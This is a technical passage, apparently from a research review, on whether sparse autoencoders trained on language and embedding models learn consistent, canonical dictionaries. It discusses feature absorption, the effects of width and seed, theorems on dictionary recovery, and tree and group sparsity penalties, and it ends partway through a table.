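Here dᵢ and d′ⱼ are unit atoms from the two dictionaries, each with m atoms. The score was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160m.

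Weak matches still add to this average, and it leaves out the encoder, which explains some of the gap between the two studies but probably not all of it. In Paulo and Belrose's first pair of SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 where the two pairings agreed and 0.33 where they did not, so the overall average was below 0.72. Song and colleagues used SAEs half as wide and a different part of the model. They also chose the training settings for each type of SAE by the highest PW-MCC over three runs, so 0.80 is what tuning for consistency can achieve. The two studies also rank the types differently. In Song and colleagues' study, TopK SAEs were among the most consistent and L1 SAEs did worse.

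Rare latents were much less consistent across dictionaries than frequent ones. Pairs that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent pairs. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents matched, on a scale of 1 to 10, the average rose from 1.7 for the least similar pairs to 8.3 for the most similar.

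### Atoms, encoders and activation patterns

Researchers can compare latents by their atoms, their encoder directions, or their activation patterns (the sets of inputs on which they fire). Training shapes encoder directions partly to avoid interference from other features. When features are nested, these three comparisons can give different results.

Suppose one run learns the correct dictionary for animals and dogs, and another learns the absorbed one:

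| Comparison between the two runs | Animal latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of atoms | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cosine similarity of encoder directions | 0.71 | 1 |
| Inputs where both fire, as a share of inputs where either fires | 80% | 100% |

Comparing atoms suggests that the dog latent changed, while comparing encoders or activation patterns suggests that the animal latent did. Both latents pass Paulo and Belrose's test, so the two dictionaries would count as fully shared, even though the animal latent in one of them does not fire on any dog. If r were 5% shorter than v, the two lower similarities would drop to 0.69 and neither latent would pass. A matching score is therefore a poor way to detect absorption.

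The measures often agree when atoms are close. Leask and colleagues found that the similarity of atoms was a good predictor of the similarity of activations when the cosine between atoms was above 0.5. But a high average similarity between atoms does not guarantee similar codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, paired the atoms of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m and found an average cosine similarity of 0.81. The sets of active latents had an overlap (intersection over union) of only 40%, so the two SAEs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents.

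Nelson and colleagues also prove that even identical dictionaries can give different codes. Their example has four atoms in one plane. If codes can be negative, either of two pairs of atoms can produce every vector in the plane, so two SAEs with the same four atoms can use different pairs.

A feature can closely match a true direction without having any causal effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), this was true of 9% of matched features in a good SAE and up to 77% in a poor one, including some with a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

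### How much of the disagreement comes from dependent features?

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption increases when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but in both cases their SAEs agreed more. Only greater width increased both absorption and disagreement.

This is a reasonable argument about what makes runs differ, but it doesn't show that absorption is rare, because absorption wouldn't make runs differ if they all absorbed the same features. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that the standard test may not suit the sublayer they used.

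Other causes can produce a lot of disagreement on their own. One of Song and colleagues' artificial data sets had 80 equally common features and no hierarchy. SAEs with 160 latents matched these features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other with an average of only 0.77. With spare latents, several atoms can match one feature well, and different runs learn different ones. When the data had 800 features and the SAEs only 80 latents, the average similarity was 0.75 to the features and 0.60 between SAEs. The wrong width alone can therefore reduce consistency to the levels seen in language models.

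When features are dependent, individual latents should vary between runs, but the subspace they span should not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents that rarely reappeared with other seeds were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. A toy model with low-dimensional groups of features behaved the same way.

Both nested and curved features would produce this result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that if a concept lies along a curve or surface in activation space, many different sets of atoms can cover it equally well. To measure how much dependence between features contributes, an experiment would have to vary only their correlations and keep their number, frequency and directions the same. The seed comparisons on language models could not do this, because nobody knows the true features.

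### Moving latents between SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents what the latent encodes, because the reconstruction then contains the same information twice.

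They called a latent "novel" if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for moving latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768:

| Type of latent | Number | Lowered the error when added alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 (96%) |
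| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 (32%) |

Adding all the novel latents cut the error by almost 10%. One of these latents responded to "make sure". Its closest atom in the smaller SAE belonged to a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of 0.35.

Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts instead of being added alongside them. These swaps almost always lowered L0, but most also raised the error. Some atoms in the larger SAE were close to several atoms in the smaller one. For example, an atom for "blue square" would be close to the atoms for both "blue" and "square".

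The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but this test can't establish that any SAE is complete, because a larger one might always add something. The 0.7 cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, as Bussmann and Leask acknowledge, and the researchers lowered it to 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2. Novel latents can also appear without a larger SAE, since the 6% of latents without a close match in another GPT-2 SAE of the same size would count as novel.

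Absorption can also cause this method to miss new information. Suppose the smaller SAE has only the animal atom v, and the larger one has an absorbed dog atom along v + r. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, so the method classifies the dog latent as a reconstruction latent, although r is new. Adding this latent to the smaller SAE would change its reconstruction of a dog from v to 2v + r, when the correct value is v + r. The squared error would stay at 1, because the extra v adds as much error as r removes.

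### Taking an SAE's atoms apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents (meta-latents) and used about four of them for each atom.

The latent for "Albert Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on a random sample of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

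Many latents in a large SAE therefore have interpretable parts. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones learn. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's atoms, and some of the rest may be specific to each latent. Splitting the "Einstein" latent into parts also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" out of them.

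A meta-SAE has the same ambiguity as any other sparse dictionary. Suppose the first SAE has an atom for animals and atoms for many dog breeds, each of which contains the directions v and r. The meta-SAE could represent the part that the breeds share with separate meta-latents for v and r, or with one meta-latent for v + r. The merged version needs fewer active meta-latents, so sparsity favours it, and absorption recurs in the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, the meta-SAE could instead copy each atom into its own meta-latent. The parts it finds therefore depend on the size and sparsity the researcher chose.

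### Making training more repeatable

Wang and colleagues tried to improve consistency by putting the latents in a fixed order. Their ordered SAE has to reconstruct the activations with only the first latent, then the first two, and so on, which pushes common features to the front. They prove that if the data determine the dictionary up to order, this objective determines the order too.

The consistency score ignores the order of the latents, so any improvement must come from easier training. On toy data, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs to 0.66, and similarity to the true dictionary rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2b, the early latents were more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average consistency over all 4,096 latents was lower.

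Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a TopK SAE. They first allowed negative code values, so that one atom can represent two opposite directions. Then they penalised similarity between atoms that are active or nearly active together, and finally they replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. They call the last two versions identifiable SAEs.

| SAE | Artificial data: atom similarity | Artificial data: overlap of active latents | Pythia-160m: atom similarity | Pythia-160m: overlap of active latents |
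|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative codes | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With similarity penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Part of that improvement comes from the artificial data, which contained negative code values that put an ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage. On Pythia, allowing negative codes helped most. The five-step encoder gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data but was slightly less consistent than the ordinary SAE on Pythia, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck. A stronger encoder may still help if training works differently, since *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for each input and reports better consistency on vision and language models.

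Some apparent consistency between dictionaries comes only from starting with the same weights. Wang and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.8 between the atoms of ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on two different text collections, but they suspect that the later atoms had barely moved from their starting values. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of archetypal SAEs, another type meant to be consistent, to shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection also started from one seed.

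### Agreeing on the wrong dictionary

If two runs learn atoms 60° apart for the same feature, at least one atom must be 30° or more from the true direction. A method that reliably recovers the true dictionary must therefore learn stable atoms across runs, although an SAE with spare latents can contain every true atom while its other atoms vary.

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that their dictionaries are correct. Under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary for animals and dogs is the absorbed one, so better training would make runs more consistent without making them correct. Runs that train perfectly would all find the absorbed dictionary, and the PW-MCC between them would be 1. Their average similarity to the correct dictionary would be 0.85, because the animal atom matches exactly and the dog atom has a cosine of 0.71.

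Song and colleagues suggest using PW-MCC as a substitute for similarity to the true dictionary, because the two rose and fell together in their artificial data and PW-MCC was a practical lower bound. That bound failed on Wang and colleagues' toy data, where the ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other than to the true dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two SAEs with small enough reconstruction errors must have nearly the same atoms and codes. One condition, which resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's, is that for every atom there must be two inputs that share only that atom. The correct dictionary for animals and dogs fails this condition too, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The absorbed dictionary meets the condition because its two latents never fire together.

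Their similarity penalty instead favors the correct dictionary. For two atoms, it equals their squared cosine similarity, which is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.5 for the absorbed one. The penalty might therefore reduce absorption, but their experiments don't test this because the artificial data had no nested features.

### How well do random directions score?

Researchers might try to choose among stable dictionaries by their scores on standard tests. To check how informative these scores are, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b with some parts fixed at random values. In one version the atoms kept their random starting directions, and in another they could move but had to stay near them.

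The second version scored 0.88 for interpretability, almost the same as the 0.90 of a fully trained SAE. On the task of detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single latent, even completely random atoms matched the fully trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 at an L0 of 225. With 73,728 latents to choose from, almost any common concept will have some latent that tracks it.

The versions differed more on a fact-editing test, where the goal is to change one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others. At higher L0, fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62, but atoms kept near their random starting directions reached 0.78.

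Two dictionaries of uniformly random atoms in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions would have almost nothing in common, because an atom's best match in the other dictionary would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09. If both can score well at detecting concepts, we can't use that score to decide which dictionary is right. A dictionary with feature absorption fits the activations far better than random atoms do, so it could easily score well too.

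Average scores can also hide problems in the latents that contribute the most activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically supply about 8% of the total activation on an input. The latents with the largest share of the activation tended to be less interpretable and more redundant. Frequent latents were also the most consistent across runs in Song and colleagues' SAEs, so the latents on which runs agree best may include some of the hardest to interpret.

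## Do larger dictionaries converge on one set of features?

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case so far for a canonical dictionary. They argue that a single true dictionary could exist even though SAEs of different sizes, seeds and training texts disagree about many features. In their account, an SAE with too few latents can hold only some of the true features, so SAEs of different sizes should differ, but each larger SAE should keep the features that smaller ones found. They prove versions of this claim and test it on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

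### The postulate

The theory rests on one assumption, that some dictionary A represents every input x exactly:

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for x, and z(x) is its code. The dictionary has M atoms of length 1. Each code has at most K non-zero values, all positive. Peng and colleagues call M the *dictionary size* and K the *description length*, measured here in active features rather than bits.

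The atoms must also satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries, so that no group of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out. If K is at least 2, the dictionary cannot contain an extra atom that combines two others, such as one for rain with umbrellas alongside separate atoms for rain and umbrellas.

### A smaller vocabulary needs longer descriptions

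Suppose a rival dictionary has m well-spread atoms, uses at most k of them per input, and also reconstructs every vector exactly. Theorem 1 limits what m and k can be, provided that the data are rich enough:

- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the rival is the true dictionary, up to the order of its atoms.
- If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K.

The data are "rich" if they contain every possible set of K features and the strengths within each set vary freely enough that the vectors don't fit into a few lower-dimensional subspaces.

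To describe lone sidewalks as well as lone trees, the "sidewalktree" vocabulary needs "notree" in addition to "nosidewalk". The extra length comes from having three words in the vocabulary instead of two, and from using two words instead of one to describe each lone object.

In the proof, rich data force the span of any K true atoms to lie inside the span of some k rival atoms, and the two spans are equal if k = K. If two sets of true atoms have only "dog" in common, their spans share only the dog direction, so the rival dictionary must have an atom in that direction. This argument fails for nested features. Every set that contains "dog" then also contains "animal", so the spans always share the whole plane of "animal" and "dog".

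For almost every choice of true directions in d dimensions, Peng and colleagues prove a much higher cost for leaving out atoms:

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

In one of the embedding models, d is 3,072, so an exact dictionary with 10% fewer atoms than the true one would need at least 309 active atoms for some inputs, however small K is.

### Common features first

Trained SAEs are never exact, and they probably have fewer latents than the model has features. Theorem 2 covers this case. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the m most common ones. An SAE with m latents then recovers every feature with

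p_i ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some atom is close to the true direction, and that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the feature.

The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active features and that the SAE may use K latents. The SAE's atoms must be well spread, and its squared error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. The strengths of the active features must take every combination of values from 0 to 1. Whenever one feature is active, any other feature must have at least some fixed chance of being absent.

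The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only as the square root of m, so quadrupling the number of latents doubles it. With K = 8, the proof also requires C to exceed 10¹⁸⁰. Even if the SAE has room for all but one of the true atoms, T(m) is still the frequency of the missing one, so with C this large, the guarantee in practice begins only when there is room for every atom. The theorem shows that recovery is possible in principle, but evidence that it happens at realistic sizes has to come from experiments.

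Peng and colleagues note that the bound is far from tight, and their simulations support this. They generated data from 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight features active per input, and trained TopK SAEs that could use eight latents per input. In one typical setting, about 94–96% of an SAE's latents had a counterpart with very similar activations in every larger SAE. This share fell sharply when the SAEs could use far fewer latents than the data required.

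### What survives when one feature implies another

Nested features violate the last condition of Theorem 2 because, for example, a dog is never present without an animal. Theorem 3 instead assumes a specific hierarchy in which features come in families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, its parent and exactly one child are active, and each child has at least a fixed probability of being the active one. If a family is common enough, the SAE has a separate latent for each of its three features, and each latent fires on nearly the same inputs on which its feature is active.

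Theorem 3 guarantees nothing about directions, because subtracting any amount of the animal direction from the dog atom leaves the firing patterns unchanged. In their simulations of nested features, Peng and colleagues therefore remove the parent's direction from both the learned child atom and the true one before comparing them. Under their theory, the canonical part of a hierarchy is the set of inputs on which each feature is active.

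Absorption would change those inputs, but Theorem 3 rules it out by requiring the strengths to take every combination of values between 0 and 1. Some dogs therefore have a strong dog feature and almost no animal feature. This makes the limit on δ, the amount of the animal direction mixed into the dog atom, zero, so any positive δ causes errors.

These errors can be small, though. Suppose the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, the animal latent is off for a quarter of all dogs, but the average squared error is only 0.008, about 1% of the average squared length of a dog vector. An L1 penalty could easily outweigh this error. A limit on the number of active latents doesn't favor a mixed atom if the limit already allows both latents to be active.

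### Which directions persist?

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each of two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. A direction counts as persistent if every larger SAE has a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Latents | Number of larger SAEs | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second seed of the same size, Gemini |
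|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The share they emphasise, about 70% at 4,096 latents, is the highest of these three sizes. But the number of persistent Gemini directions rose with size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, which fits a growing set of shared features. The lower share at 32,768 latents probably reflects training more than size, because just 54% of the directions at that size had a match even in an SAE that differed only in its seed.

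As in the seed comparisons, a threshold of 0.7 is too loose to exclude absorption, because the animal direction would count as persistent even if a larger SAE had only an absorbed dog atom. Comparing how strongly latents fire on each text is a better check. By that measure, 60% of the latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents persisted, as did 66% of those in the Nemotron one.

Common features persisted more often, as expected from Theorem 2. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, when one persistent and one non-persistent direction were picked at random, the persistent one belonged to the more common feature about 80–92% of the time.

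They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as data sets with and without Wikipedia content. Any two of these SAEs for the same model shared 26–59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and usually about 1%. This is a weak baseline, because principal components can rotate a lot when the data change slightly. SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds would be a better comparison. These shared 87% of their directions at 4,096 latents and 54% at 32,768, so changing the texts probably removes some matches but far from all.

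The two embedding models also shared some features. About 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 latents in each model's largest SAE had a counterpart in the other model's SAE, with activations correlated at 0.7 or higher.

### Parents that vanish and return

Researchers usually expect larger SAEs to split general features into ever more specific ones. Peng and colleagues predict that a general feature can disappear as an SAE grows and then come back. They explain this with a family of three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", and call a learned atom that mixes several true ones a "molecule":

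- With one latent for the family, its atom points along 2·pet + cat + dog, and it fires for every pet.
- With two latents, the atoms are pet + cat and pet + dog, and neither latent fires for every pet.
- With three latents, each feature has its own, so the "pet" latent is back.

The example doesn't include a reason for the third step. If all strengths are 1 and every pet is a cat or a dog, the two mixed atoms already reconstruct everything with one active latent, and a third atom cannot improve on that. Bringing back the "pet" latent would help only if the strengths vary separately, making two atoms insufficient, and the SAE can activate two latents for each pet.

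The clearest case in the Gemini SAEs concerns words that start with "a". For each SAE, Peng and colleagues chose the latent that best detected these words and measured how many words with particular beginnings it caught:

| Latents | Active latents per text | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

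In the middle SAE, other latents fired instead on many of the missing words. One of them fired on 87% of the "ab" words, and its atom contained part of the "a" direction, as expected under absorption.

The limit on active latents also rose from 32 to 128 between the last two rows. When Peng and colleagues trained smaller SAEs with a limit of 128, the drop and return disappeared, so the "a" example is not good evidence that extra width brings a parent back. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse at low L0.

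The atoms also changed as expected. Among the latents that best detected the various "a" beginnings, the median cosine similarity between atoms fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest. If each atom mixed the same amount δ of a shared parent direction with its own perpendicular direction, δ would be about 0.41 in the first SAE and 0.09 in the second. The limit on active latents also doubled between these two SAEs, so either the larger dictionary or the higher limit could be responsible.

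A broader test used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, the best single latent for a category detected it most accurately in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, whether the category was general or specific. A larger SAE offers more latents to choose from, which improves the best match even among random directions, although the test scored the chosen latent on new examples. For cities, the test gave the model a question such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE reliably detected the continent without it.

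Larger SAEs also separated some merged features. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The largest SAE had a separate latent for each.

### Or does splitting never end?

Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion about very wide dictionaries. With an L1 penalty and unlimited atoms, the optimum has one atom per ray of data, so parents disappear for good. Both results can be correct, because they start from different assumptions:

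| | Peng and colleagues | Dorrell |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | At most K active latents | L1 penalty on code values |
| Allowed atoms | Well spread | Any directions of length 1 |
| Active features per input | Exactly K in the recovery theorems | Any number |
| Wide dictionaries | Up to the true number of features | Unlimited |

The sparsity rule matters because adding a spare atom for rain with umbrellas lowers L1 but usually doesn't lower L0 if the strengths of rain and umbrellas vary separately. A limit of two active latents therefore gives no reason to add the atom. The theorems' requirement that atoms be well spread would rule it out anyway, but TopK training doesn't enforce that requirement, so the theorems are little help in predicting what a real SAE does with spare latents.

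The largest SAE, with 131,072 atoms, is also far from Dorrell's endpoint, which may need as many atoms as there are data points (about 90 million for these embeddings). Under an L1 penalty, a parent feature might return at moderate width and disappear again in a much wider SAE.

Existing simulations do not settle whether larger dictionaries converge on one set of features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with no more latents than true features, so none had spare latents. Plascencia trained L1 SAEs with twice as many latents as features. Compared with SAEs of the true size at the same penalty and nesting, the median best cosine rose from 0.57 to 0.71, but 5 of the 20 wider SAEs also had several atoms for the same feature. The wider SAEs' codes were also too dense to meet the conditions of the recovery theorems.

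A better experiment would use artificial data with a known number M of features, some of them nested, and train SAEs with between M/8 and 8M latents. At each size, one set of SAEs would use TopK with the correct number of active latents, and another an L1 penalty of fixed strength. The researcher would measure how often each parent's latent fires when one of its children is present. If Peng and colleagues are right about trained SAEs, parent latents in the TopK SAEs should resume firing with their children by about M latents and still do so at 8M. If Dorrell's optimum describes trained SAEs, parent latents in the L1 SAEs should fire with their children less often as width grows, and the number of active latents per input should fall towards one.

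Repeating this with different ranges of parent and child strengths would show how much the return of parent features depends on child features that can be much stronger than their parents. If parent features disappeared from the wide TopK SAEs as well, the assumption to doubt would be that the atoms are well spread, since training does not guarantee this.

### Do the results hold inside language models?

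Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest studying the internal activations of language models next. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, also used two embedding models. No one seems to have directly replicated the results on language-model activations yet. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate theory, in which SAEs whose latents fire above a threshold can identify a unique set of atoms under stronger conditions. This claim is related, but the paper does not replicate the results on growing width.

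The closest evidence from language models suggests that larger dictionaries do not converge, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in the wider Gemma Scope SAEs. On Peng and colleagues' account, those SAEs may still be too small or allow too few active latents, so parent features could return once these limits are raised. That explanation could be used to excuse any failure unless a test fixes the number of active latents in advance and states the width by which parent features should return.

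Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether SAE latents add up as the postulate suggests. They gave Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then inserted up to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fired on the noun should keep firing while new ones become active, but some of the original latents switched off. In artificial data with known features, the original latents stayed active when the SAEs were wide enough.

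This is evidence against treating SAE latents as simple building blocks, but weaker evidence against true atomic features. Absorption would also switch off a general latent when a more specific one fires, and the adjectives may change how the model itself represents the noun.

Much of the material for a replication already exists. *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes a series of SAEs for studying splitting, with about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, trained on the same layers of Gemma 2 models. They use the same sparsity penalties but can differ in the number of active latents (L0), so a researcher would have to separate the effects of width and L0. *SAEBench* (2025) covers Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents, but *The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimates that the largest received about a quarter of the training they would need to converge as well as the smaller ones. If parent features did not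 reappear at that size, insufficient training could be the reason.

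## Can a tree or group penalty single out the hierarchical dictionary?

L0 and L1 penalize all latents alike, so neither can account for the fact that every dog is an animal. Statisticians developed penalties that can, known as *structured sparsity* penalties, years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The researcher specifies in advance which code values belong together, or which may be non-zero only when certain others are, and the penalty is lower for codes that follow the pattern.

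### Groups that switch on and off together

Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied regressions in which one factor needs several coefficients. Blood type is an example, and dropping only some of its coefficients makes little sense. Their *group lasso* adds up the lengths of the groups:

λ(‖z₁‖₂ + ‖z₂‖₂ + …)

Here each z with a subscript is a list of the values in one group, and ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Yuan and Lin also allow larger groups to have larger weights. The squared error has a factor of ½ in this work and in the calculations below.

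If all the atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, we can compute the best code from the values that would minimise the error alone. The penalty sets a group to zero if its length is at most λ, and otherwise multiplies its values by 1 − λ/length. With λ = 1, the group (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.6, 0.6) has length 0.85 and becomes (0, 0).

Yuan and Lin point out that their group-penalty solution does not depend on which perpendicular directions represent a factor, whereas the L1 solution does. A group penalty therefore cannot determine a dictionary's atoms within a group, because rotating the group's perpendicular atoms, and its code values to match, leaves both the reconstruction and the length of the code unchanged.

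For example, v and r could form one group. A dog has the code (1, 1), with length 1.414, and any other animal has the code (1, 0), with length 1. Replacing the atoms with (v + r)/√2 and (v − r)/√2 changes a dog's code to (1.414, 0) and the other animals' code to (0.707, 0.707), but the lengths are still 1.414 and 1. The penalty therefore cannot distinguish "animal" and "what dogs add" from two mixtures of them.

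If training fixes only the length of each atom, the group penalty even favours atoms that point in more similar directions. In the δ family of exact dictionaries, a dog's code has length √(2 − 2δ + 2δ²), which falls from 1.414 at δ = 0 to 1.225 at δ = 0.5.

### Identifying blocks instead of atoms

*On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding* (Kong and Lucey, 2015) shows when group sparsity determines a dictionary's blocks. Suppose the true dictionary consists of equal-sized blocks of atoms, and no two different codes with at most s active blocks give the same vector. Suppose a second dictionary with the same block size can also use s blocks to reproduce every vector that the true one makes from s blocks. Then the second dictionary's blocks must be the true ones in some order, with an arbitrary invertible mixing of the atoms inside each block. With one atom per block, this reduces to Hillar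 and Sommer's theorem.

If animal and dog share a block, the whole δ family comes from mixing inside that block, since r + δv is a combination of r and v. All these dictionaries then count as one answer, and the theorem can apply despite the nesting. But the theorem requires every combination of s blocks to occur, with every set of values inside them. This fails if one block implies another, so the researcher must put all dependent features into the same block beforehand.

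*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the idea to language models. Its SAE divides the latents into groups and keeps only the s groups whose vectors of latent values are longest. There is no sparsity penalty inside a group. The SAE also penalizes the sum of the singular values of each group's encoder-decoder product, to discourage unnecessary dimensions within a group.

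The paper proves that, under four conditions, this objective recovers the subspace of a single feature with two or more dimensions. The feature's values must be spread evenly over all directions in the subspace, the group must have enough atoms, only one group may be active at a time, and the second penalty must not be too strong. Every optimal solution then uses one group, and the solutions differ only in which group they use and in a rotation within the subspace. Animals and dogs do not meet the first condition, because their values lie along only two directions in their plane.

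On GPT-2, with the same data and training budget, the grouped SAE had an average absorption score of 0.046 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.114 for TopK, the best of five ordinary SAE types. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, the grouped SAE's absorption was 18.3%, compared with 24.0% for an existing SAE that had twice as much training data and more active latents. One group of six atoms in the GPT-2 SAE responded to days, months, years and seasons, whereas earlier SAEs used 35 atoms for days, months and years alone.

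Grouping can lower the absorption score without determining δ, because a group that contains both v and r stays active for dogs no matter how its atoms divide the plane. The paper acknowledges that finding a subspace does not provide interpretable coordinates within it.

### A penalty built on a tree

A group treats its members alike, but a hierarchy is one-sided. Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, expressed this with overlapping groups. They wanted regressions to include the interaction of two variables only after including each variable separately. For a parent value z₁ and a child value z₂, their penalty is

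‖(z₁, z₂)‖ + |z₂|

The parent can be on alone and is then penalized once, but the child is always penalized twice. When the child is on, a small parent activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. Going from (z₁, z₂) = (0, 1) to (0.1, 1), where z₁ is the parent and z₂ is the child, raises the L2 norm only from 1 to 1.005, while the L1 norm would increase by the full 0.1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the penalty has zero slope in z₁ at z₁ = 0 when the child is on, so the parent will almost surely come on too. This requires a norm other than L1 inside the groups. With L1, the penalty would be |z₁| + 2|z₂|, which penalizes the parent equally whether or not the child is on.

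Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, used this penalty to learn dictionaries whose atoms form a tree. Their rule is that a latent may be active only if all its ancestors are, or equivalently that when a latent is off, all its descendants are off. Each node defines one group, containing itself and its descendants, and the penalty is

Ω(z) = the sum over groups g of w_g‖z_g‖

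The weights w_g are positive, and the norm is either L2 or L∞, the largest absolute value in the group.

To find a code, their algorithm alternates between a step that lowers the reconstruction error and a step that shrinks the code. The shrinking step, called a *proximal operator*, takes the current values u and finds the z that minimises ½‖u − z‖² + λΩ(z). This is normally hard when groups overlap, but Jenatton and colleagues prove that, for a tree with either norm, shrinking each group once gives the exact answer as long as the algorithm works from the leaves to the root.

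With two nodes there are two shrinkages. The first lowers the dog value by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ. The second shrinks animal and dog together, either by a common factor (L2) or by cutting the largest values down to a common ceiling (L∞). With λ = 0.2 and unit weights:

| Start (animal, dog) | After shrinking {dog} | After both, L2 | After both, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) | (0.84, 0.68) | (0.8, 0.8) |
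| (1, 0.15) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0.05, 1) | (0.05, 0.8) | (0.04, 0.60) | (0.05, 0.6) |

In the last row, an L1 penalty would set the animal value to zero, because 0.05 is below 0.2. The tree penalty keeps it on because the dog is on.

SAE codes cannot be negative, and Jenatton and colleagues warn that this constraint can break the rule. For example, a negative animal value is set to zero, while the dog value may stay positive.

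### Animals and dogs under the tree norm

Make animal the root and dog its child, with both weights equal to 1. Animals other than dogs then cost 1 in every dictionary of the family, so the cost of a dog decides between them:

| δ | Code for a dog | L1 (two separate roots) | L2 tree norm | L∞ tree norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.414 | 2 |
| 0.31 | (0.69, 1.047) | 1.737 | 2.301 | 2.094 |
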